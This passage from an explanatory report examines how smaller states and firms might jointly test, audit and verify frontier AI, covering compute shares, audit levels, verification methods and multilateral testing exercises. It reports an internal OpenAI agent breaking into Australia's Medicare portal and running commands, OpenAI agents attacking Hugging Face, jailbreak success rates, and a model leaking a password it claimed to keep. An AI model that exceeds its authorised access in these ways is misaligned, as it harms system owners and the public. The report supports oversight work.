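# Joint safety institutions among smaller states and firms for verifying frontier AI

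## What problem would joint safety institutions address?

A joint safety institution for frontier AI is a body through which several states or companies share the work of checking the most capable AI systems. It might test the models, audit the firms that build them, or confirm that the parties to an agreement keep it. The case for such bodies starts with the fact that a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models, while the risks reach every country. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that governments elsewhere have to govern models built by foreign companies that they can neither license nor tax.

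### Frontier AI, compute and three kinds of checking

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* uses the phrase in much the same way. Because the frontier keeps moving, some lawmakers have chosen to measure compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, so 10,000 H100s at full speed would need nearly four months to reach California's threshold. Analysts also measure compute as a stock of chips, converted into "H100-equivalents", or as the electrical power the chips draw.

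AI safety institutes are government bodies that study the risks of advanced models and run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In April 2026 one of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluated Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

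An audit compares a company's safety and security practices with a stated standard. The auditor checks who can copy the model's files, whether staff ran the tests they had promised, and what they did after a bad result. A model could do well in every evaluation while the company stores it carelessly, and only an audit would reveal that.

Verification means checking, without relying on a party's word, that it is keeping an agreed rule. Suppose a group of states agreed that nobody would train a model using more than 10^26 operations without giving outside testers access to it. Auditors could visit every known developer and read its records, and a government could compel a firm on its own territory that refused. The other states would still know little about an undeclared training run, perhaps in a government data centre. No court has the authority to order the parties to give inspectors access,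 and the government that appoints the auditors may be the one under suspicion. Inspectors would need evidence that a rival state could accept, and they would have to gather it without taking the secrets of the firm or country they inspect. A good audit can supply only part of that evidence.

### How few countries and companies build it

*Capability club*, an early 2026 essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's supercomputing capacity at around 90%. That agrees with data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models. But such percentages depend a good deal on what is counted, so the table gives three measures by country. The figures for models and investment are from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), which takes them from South Korea's science ministry and Stanford's AI Index.

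| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Computing power by the country where the machines stand, whoever owns them | Epoch AI |
| Notable models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | South Korea: 8 | Models on Epoch AI's list of notable models | Brookings |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | about $286 billion | $12.4 billion | no figure given | Private money only, which leaves out much of China's state-directed funding | Brookings |

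The table's compute figures are old for such a fast-moving field. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's later data on chip ownership to put China's current share at around 11%. The difference from the table's figure doesn't show a decline, because the forecast measures gigawatts by owner, while the table measures performance by location. For 2031, the forecast assumes a share of around 15% for China and around 5% for Europe.

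The United States and China lead frontier AI by more than counts of models show. ECFR counts 73 cutting-edge models released by the two countries in 2024 and 13 by the rest of the world. South Korea released eight notable models in 2025, compared with China's 35, but Brookings judges that the Korean models are not on a par with the leading American and Chinese systems. In August 2026, Poleg used Epoch AI's database to weight each model by its estimated training compute, and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

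The 23-fold American lead over China in investment partly reflects the omission of Chinese state money from the figures. For smaller states, the absolute sums matter more than this ratio. Brookings expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure.

Those five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest American "hyperscalers", or operators of very large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Reuters's statement that five hyperscalers "control" about 70% is probably based on an estimate of this kind. Epoch AI's estimate counts chips in H100-equivalents, and it is less precise than it looks because a significant minority of the world's chips has to be assigned to an "Other" category of owners. Stanford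 HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. When the total was about 15 million, the chips drew over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

According to Epoch AI, however, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, while Google both owns chips and builds frontier models. The leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, although Epoch AI tentatively thinks their share could grow a great deal within a few years. Rules for developers and rules for data centre owners would therefore apply to partly different firms. In either case, inspectors would have few companies to visit, but only one or two governments could order most of those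 companies to cooperate.

### Who counts as a middle power

Writers on AI policy often call the better-placed states outside the United States and China "middle powers". The term has no settled meaning. Schwab and colleagues note that international relations scholars have tied it to material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how states describe themselves. In work on AI, it has come to mean the most advanced economies apart from the United States and China. ECFR lists the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. When the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, used the phrase in April 2026, she named France, Germany and Canada as partners.

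Schwab and colleagues object that a test of wealth leaves out countries whose rules matter. In their sample, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers. Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Schwab and colleagues instead include jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy models. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral, a French company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, train general-purpose models, but their estimated compute is below California's threshold.

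A broad definition of "smaller states" is most useful for discussing how they might pool resources. It covers any state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, skill or market size to affect AI policy. But a group limited to rich economies could more easily pay for laboratories and staff, while a wider group would bring more markets and, presumably, more disagreement about what to demand.

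### The Medicare portal

In 2026, Australia learned that being a rich country with its own AI safety institute guaranteed little. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest chronology of the breach, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent (a model that can act on computer systems by itself) was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it moved on to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained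 a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.

The damage was slight. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use. The delay angered Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

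The three months divide into nearly eight weeks in which OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach, four weeks in which it knew and the Australian government did not, and nine days in which the information passed through that government. A duty to report would have shortened the middle period, but none existed. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that notifying was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law (Jose, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had argued after an earlier incident that the industry lacks a standard for such disclosures. Australia was responsible for the last nine days, and an international body would not have prevented that delay. During the first eight weeks, tests of publicly available models would have missed the agent because OpenAI was running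 it internally. Someone with access to the company's internal runs might have caught it, but no outside government had that access.

It is less clear that the remedy has to be international. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised computer access. Australia has since chosen to legislate by itself. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that in November Albanese's government announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cyber incidents rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. The plan will test how much one middle power can do alone, because an Australian regulator may not be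 able to learn what happens on servers in the United States.

### What states and firms could pool

The most obvious problem is a lack of technical capacity. Testing a frontier model takes specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, secure computers, and access to a form of the model that the public never sees. The UK's institute has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from its work. Most governments have nothing comparable. When Australia announced that its AI Safety Institute would carry out independent assessments, Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the people to do this were in the plan. If twenty states each hired their own testers, they would compete for the same few specialists and send each developer twenty sets of requests. A small developer has a similar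 problem, since it would have to employ experts in several kinds of danger all year to test new models for only a few weeks.

Testers may find a danger, but a state can act on it only if it has the legal power to demand information, order a test, fine a company or keep a model off its market. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the provisions they identified are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and almost no evaluation body has the power to act on its findings. The prohibitions they recorded address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait until harm occurs.

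A single state can pass stricter laws, but most of the relevant staff, records and machines are in the host state, where the developer or its data centres are located and whose law binds them first. The United States used that position in June 2026, when, as Brookings recounts, an export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. No middle power could have issued or overridden that order. If many states set the same conditions, however, a developer that refused them would lose more than one modest market. Schwab and colleagues add that states can close many of the gaps in their own laws without waiting for each other or for an international agreement.

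The third thing smaller states and firms could pool is commitments to test models before release, report incidents and hold back models that fail. A firm that makes such a commitment alone may lose customers to a rival that does not, and a small state that insists on tests may get new models late or not at all. These risks are smaller when competitors and neighbours make the same commitments and keep them, and verification is needed to check that they do. States and companies have begun to make joint declarations, including the Call for Control, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, and the Paris Call of that November.

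It is uncertain how many governments want to go further. ECFR argued that most middle powers had little interest in cooperating on governance and cared more about innovation. It cited Japan's AI law and India's light-touch approach, and advised middle powers to begin with joint development. But that essay appeared before the summer's incidents, and Australia, one of the countries on its list, is now drafting penalties.

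## What would have to be checked, and how?

Evaluations, audits and verification require different kinds of access. Testers can learn a lot from a model's answers, while auditors need internal documents and conversations with staff. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run needs to know how tens of thousands of chips have been used over several months. Developers control access to their own models and records, but much of what the inspector needs belongs to data centre owners and chip designers, and the host state decides whether inspectors can enter.

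### Testing a model

Testers give a model questions or tasks and check its responses for dangerous skills, such as hacking, or bad behaviour, such as lying, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anyone with an account can run many of these tests on a released model, and groups of governments have already done so.

Testers need the developer's help for the more revealing tests. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, so finding out what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards requires a version without them. Testers may also want checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the model's chain of thought (the text it produces while working towards an answer). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Agents need more elaborate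 tests, with tools to use and computer systems to act on.

Tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. When a model fails to write working attack code, the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the settings where testers obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that results become less accurate as testers move from one model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together.

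Developers and testers also have secrets to protect. Developers fear the theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Testers want to hide their prompts, because a developer that knew them could train the model to answer them well. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested a Google model without either side revealing its secrets. The two parties first approved the test code using hardware attestation, in which a chip gives cryptographic proof of the program it is running. The encrypted prompts and weights then went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. In a separate evaluation, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to look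 for harmful content in a Singaporean context.

Singapore's test suggests that a small state can examine a proprietary model without disclosing its questions, though the test still needed Google's agreement. AVERI's test covered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was far from the frontier by then, and AVERI gave Google a confidential report instead of publishing a score. Enclaves also have limits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state. They also pointed out that testers must confirm that the model they are testing is the one the developer actually trained or deployed.

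### Auditing a developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine a company as a whole, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. An audit might show that a developer controls its flagship model well but miss a riskier one in internal use, like the agent that entered the Medicare portal. The company might relax a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the auditors leave. Or its public interface might be secure while the weights on its training cluster are vulnerable to theft.

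Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. With black-box access, auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets them study its inner workings, and grey-box access falls between the two. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
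|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents; some key staff | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; compute records; safety cases; past incidents; staff in several departments | Hidden training runs; problems in systems outside the sample | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
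| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring or the chips | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; facilities, at short notice; several independent teams with full access | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

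At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun some of the company's tests, read the records of release decisions, and ask staff whether practice matches policy. They also confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They would still probably miss a training run that the company deliberately hid. Ruling out such a run requires at least AAL-3, at which auditors account for all of the company's computing. A very suspicious party still wouldn't trust AAL-3 when the stakes were high. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 in an agreement between the United States and China, and they think it would need government involvement.

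The cost figures are very uncertain, but even the largest are small sums for a group of governments. The source of the money may matter more than the amount, because from AAL-3 upwards it must come from someone other than the company under audit. Smaller states could provide it jointly, though the company would still have to let the auditors in.

The proposal deserves some caution, because several of its authors work for organisations that examine frontier developers, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research. They stand to benefit from more demand for such work, although they also call for a body to supervise auditors. The dates for the two highest levels depend on investments that Brundage and colleagues were asking others to make.

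### Evaluators inside the companies

*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is an example of what outsiders could see before companies began to let them work inside. It concerned a risk report from Anthropic. The reviewers had a fair amount of information, but all of it came from Anthropic: five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of the company's internal review, and its answers to more than two dozen questions.

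In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises. They had two days at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Access to records is therefore of limited use to a small team that has no reliable way to analyze them.

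In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies and giving them access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control by the company, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

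Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. According to Reuters, METR promised to describe the scope and limits of its work. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate tier for evaluators who see more than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

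METR's position looks like assurance level AAL-2 with unusually good access to staff. The ban on examining model architecture rules out the full white-box access of AAL-3.

A METR report from November on the pace of Anthropic's research shows why redactions matter. The work, which METR began before the embedding and separately from it, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had redacted a lot because the details were commercially sensitive and might help others speed up too. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. METR stated that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards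 Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish's worry about helping others speed up is reasonable, but it does not explain why a few government officials could not read the full version in confidence, as Brundage and colleagues suggest regulators should sometimes do.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the company said it would open to them as each evaluation required, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms are narrower than that list suggests:

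- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice. It cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two have only provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
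- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It cannot share results about internal models with the public.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Most of these details come from Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If he is right, they are closer to evaluations than to audits, even if assessors have deep access to the models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI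 answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

Independence is also a problem at Anthropic. The first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

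Anthropic compares its system with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its supervisor. No reported term gives any government, domestic or foreign, a right to METR's findings.

### Verifying an agreement

Checking a limit on training or deployment is harder, because inspectors must show that something did not happen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, splits the task according to whether a party has declared its use of compute. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that the developer produced the model as it claims and that the model meets requirements such as passing an evaluation. To rule out undeclared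 work, they must show that known data centres have no unexplained computing time and that nobody has hidden a data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

Baker and colleagues name six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all of those tasks.

Two on-chip security features could together produce logs that inspectors analyse without seeing the developer's secrets. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing protects data in an enclave while the chip processes it.

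Off-chip network taps, vetted by all parties, intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Off-chip analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power. Inspectors use these measurements to estimate how much computing a site has done and check whether the declared jobs add up to that total. They also rerun samples of the declared jobs to see whether the results match.

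The remaining layers rely on people. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations confidentially, and interviews with personnel may expose inconsistent stories. National intelligence activities include human sources and intercepted communications.

| Layer | Readiness, July 2025 | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Some features are common, but versions fit for verification face unsolved technical and security problems | Chip designers and makers, data centre owners, host state |
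| Off-chip network taps | Needs further research, manufacturing and testing; some versions would fit existing chips | Data centre owners, developers, host state |
| Off-chip analog sensors | As for network taps; inspectors also need a separate computer cluster that all sides trust | Data centre owners, developers, host state |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear | Staff, and a host state that does not punish them |
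| Interviews of personnel | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear | Developers, staff, host state |
| National intelligence activities | In use for other purposes; effectiveness unclear | Nobody in the country under inspection |

The layers seem a little less independent than Baker and colleagues suggest when they call them largely independent and say that one may catch what another misses. Interviews and whistleblower programmes depend on the same workforce, and both would probably fail if only a few loyal people knew of a violation. Network taps and analog sensors both need trusted clusters to analyse their data. Intelligence agencies provide a separate source of evidence, but a state can seldom show others how it obtained that evidence, so a coalition partner may be unable to check it.

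Scher and Thiergart organise the problem by what the parties want to know: where the chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether an evaluation is authentic. They agree that most technical methods need years of research and that interviews and whistleblowers could help sooner. The main difference is the weight they give to physical inspection. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in, and this access can often replace technology that isn't ready.

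Scher and Thiergart also favour tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres, much as nuclear inspectors account for nuclear material. They describe a physical limit that is not in Baker and colleagues' list of layers. Inspectors could group chips, say 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train one large model together. This would restrict what the owner could do with the machines, so it would need more political will than monitoring by camera.

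Both papers are mainly about powerful states checking each other. Neither includes a way for inspectors from third countries to enter a data centre if its host state objects.

### A limit of 10^26 operations

Suppose that states agree on a rule that no training run above 10^26 operations may start without a passed evaluation. In practice, a training run might achieve 40% of an H100's peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. With 30,000 chips:

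30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

That comes to 69 million chip-hours. The 30,000 chips would use about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, assuming the average power draw implied by The Decoder's figures for the world's AI chips.

The rule has a gap because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Belfield (2024) observes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after training. The evaluation would have to cover the developer's previous model or a smaller one trained by the same method. Alternatively, the developer could submit a safety case for the planned run. Belfield envisages advance notice, and eventually a risk assessment before training and independent tests before release. The states could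 also require tests of checkpoints during training. After about ten days, the run would have used a tenth of its compute, and a bad result at that point could stop it.

Before the start, inspectors could read the developer's notice of the site, the number of chips and the planned dates, and visit the site to count the chips and see how the owner had connected them. They could also examine the evaluation result. If the testers had recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the model they tested, the inspectors could later confirm that nobody had substituted another model.

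During the run, a power meter would show a heavy load for about three months, but other computing can look similar. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work by such outside measurements if a state wanted to deceive inspectors. Belfield mentions a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but inspectors learn nothing else about its work.

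After the training run, inspectors could repeat part of it. They would choose two successive checkpoints, rerun the training between them with the same code and data, and check whether the first checkpoint led to the second. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 29 days to repeat 1% of the run. The developer would have to trust the cluster with some of its most valuable secrets, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

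To detect an undeclared training run, inspectors would have to look at the chip time they could not account for. If they could account for 95% of chip time at a data centre with 100,000 chips, the missing 5% would be equivalent to 5,000 chips, which would take about 19 months to reach 10^26 operations. At a site with a million chips, the same 5% would reach that total in 58 days. Inspectors would therefore have to account for a larger share of chip time at larger sites. They would also have to add up the gaps across sites, because developers can increasingly spread training over several locations. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of an amount that might matter.

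The compute threshold makes verification harder. In September 2024, Belfield described 10^26 operations as more than anyone had yet used for a training run. The 30,000 chips in the example are now less than 0.2% of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world's AI compute. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would give inspectors fewer and larger runs to find, since each would need 300,000 such chips for the same 96 days. But better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a higher limit might let dangerous models through. The states would also have to decide whether reinforcement learning after the main training run counts towards the total. Even if inspectors could confirm that a developer had kept to the limit, that would not show whether the limit made anyone safer.

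### Who has to agree

A coalition's position depends on where the data centres are. If a data centre is on a member's territory, that member can require inspection by law. The table assumes the more common case, in which the developer and its data centres are in a country outside the coalition. That country could legally compel an unwilling developer to accept inspection. It could also block a willing developer, as the American order on Anthropic's models showed in June.

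| Check | Could a coalition do it alone? | Developer's consent | Host state's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a released model | Yes | Not needed, unless the developer blocks access | Not normally needed |
| Test an unreleased model, or one without safeguards | No | Needed | Not normally needed, but it can forbid access |
| Audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 | No | Needed | Not normally needed, but it can forbid access |
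| Audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 | No | Needed | Probably needed at AAL-3; needed at AAL-4 |
| Study satellite images, public records and intelligence | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Run a whistleblower channel | Yes | Not needed | Needed to protect staff from punishment |
| Interview current staff about compliance | No | Needed in practice | Probably needed |
| Count chips, or install network taps and sensors | No | Needed, along with the data centre owner's | Needed |
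| Use on-chip security features for verification | No | Needed, along with the chip designer's | Needed |
| Rerun part of a training run | No | Needed | Needed |

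## What have governments learned from testing AI models together?

Nine states and the European Union have shared some of the work of testing AI models since November 2024, through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. No other body comes closer to a joint testing institution for frontier AI, and the Paris Call relies on it. The members have reported three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. These were meant more to compare testing methods than to find out whether particular models were safe, so they are mainly evidence about how well institutes can divide the work and rely on each other's results.

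### A network without obligations

Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China is not a member. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out plans for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, and qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members may share the results of their own evaluations but don't have to, and the statement has no rules on what members must keep secret. It creates no secretariat and gives no member a right to examine models built in another member's territory.

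After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members removed "safety" from the Network's name. The Network's work under its founding statement had included suggesting ways to reduce the risks of AI, while its new purpose is to advance the science of measurement and evaluation. The UK became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026, the G7's digital ministers agreed that France would start discussions with the Network's members and the OECD on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare, as Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports.

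### Three institutes, one model

In the pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension, including questions that the text doesn't answer. Both were probably too easy to separate the best models by then, but the institutes accepted this because they were studying the process of testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

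| Benchmark | United States | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % of answers exactly right | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 89.9 at first; 96.2 after debugging |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 77.5 |

The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes.

On the maths problems, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in their limits on the length of the model's reasoning and in how their software extracted the final answer. Fixing these differences raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, which implies that about six in ten of the mistakes it had first counted came from the test set-up.

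Debugging could not remove the gap in reading comprehension, because the institutes had chosen different prompts on purpose. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. All three results are legitimate, but the American one better shows what the model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. If a rule banned any model scoring above 80 on a test of a dangerous skill, a gap like this would mean the same model was allowed on the British and Singaporean results but banned on the American one.

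The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had written all their examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, so the members concluded they needed native speakers to make the comparison fairer.

### Ten languages

For the next exercise, the members translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). Singapore tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 with them in ten languages. Both models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights. Another model graded the responses, and then people at the institutes graded them again. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human graders found 85.1% of one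 model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results were generally a little worse in other languages than in English, by at most about 10–15%.

Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English. When Japan's institute ran its own tests, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

The exercise also showed that the automated grader missed many unacceptable responses. It disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. These rates understate the problem, because most responses are harmless and even a lenient grader gets those right. Among 400 Japanese responses from one model, people judged 81 unacceptable, and the automated grader caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It raised no false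 alarms in either set, so the Japanese team thought it promising for screening, but a regulator would probably worry more about the 59 unacceptable responses it missed across both sets.

The grader's most common mistake was to miss harmful content that a model provided after giving a warning. It also made simpler mistakes. In a French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. When asked for the password, the model said it couldn't reveal it but could remind the user that the password was not "Delta012". The grader decided that the model had kept the secret.

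Human graders also disagreed with each other. A French and an English response about how to disable copyright enforcement had similar content, but only the French grader thought the details were specific enough to act on. Canadian graders pointed out that the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada in 2016, so a request meant to test for infringement was harmless there. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses. The rest are still a problem for a joint institution, because its members may need different answer keys for the same questions.

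A separate part of the exercise tested Mistral Large's hacking skills. The UK ran 800 attempts at Cybench, a public set of professional-level hacking challenges, and 130,000 at a benchmark France had developed internally. Japan and South Korea translated the tests into their languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members agreed on their prompting strategies before this round, so they had much less to reconcile than in the pilot.

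### Agents

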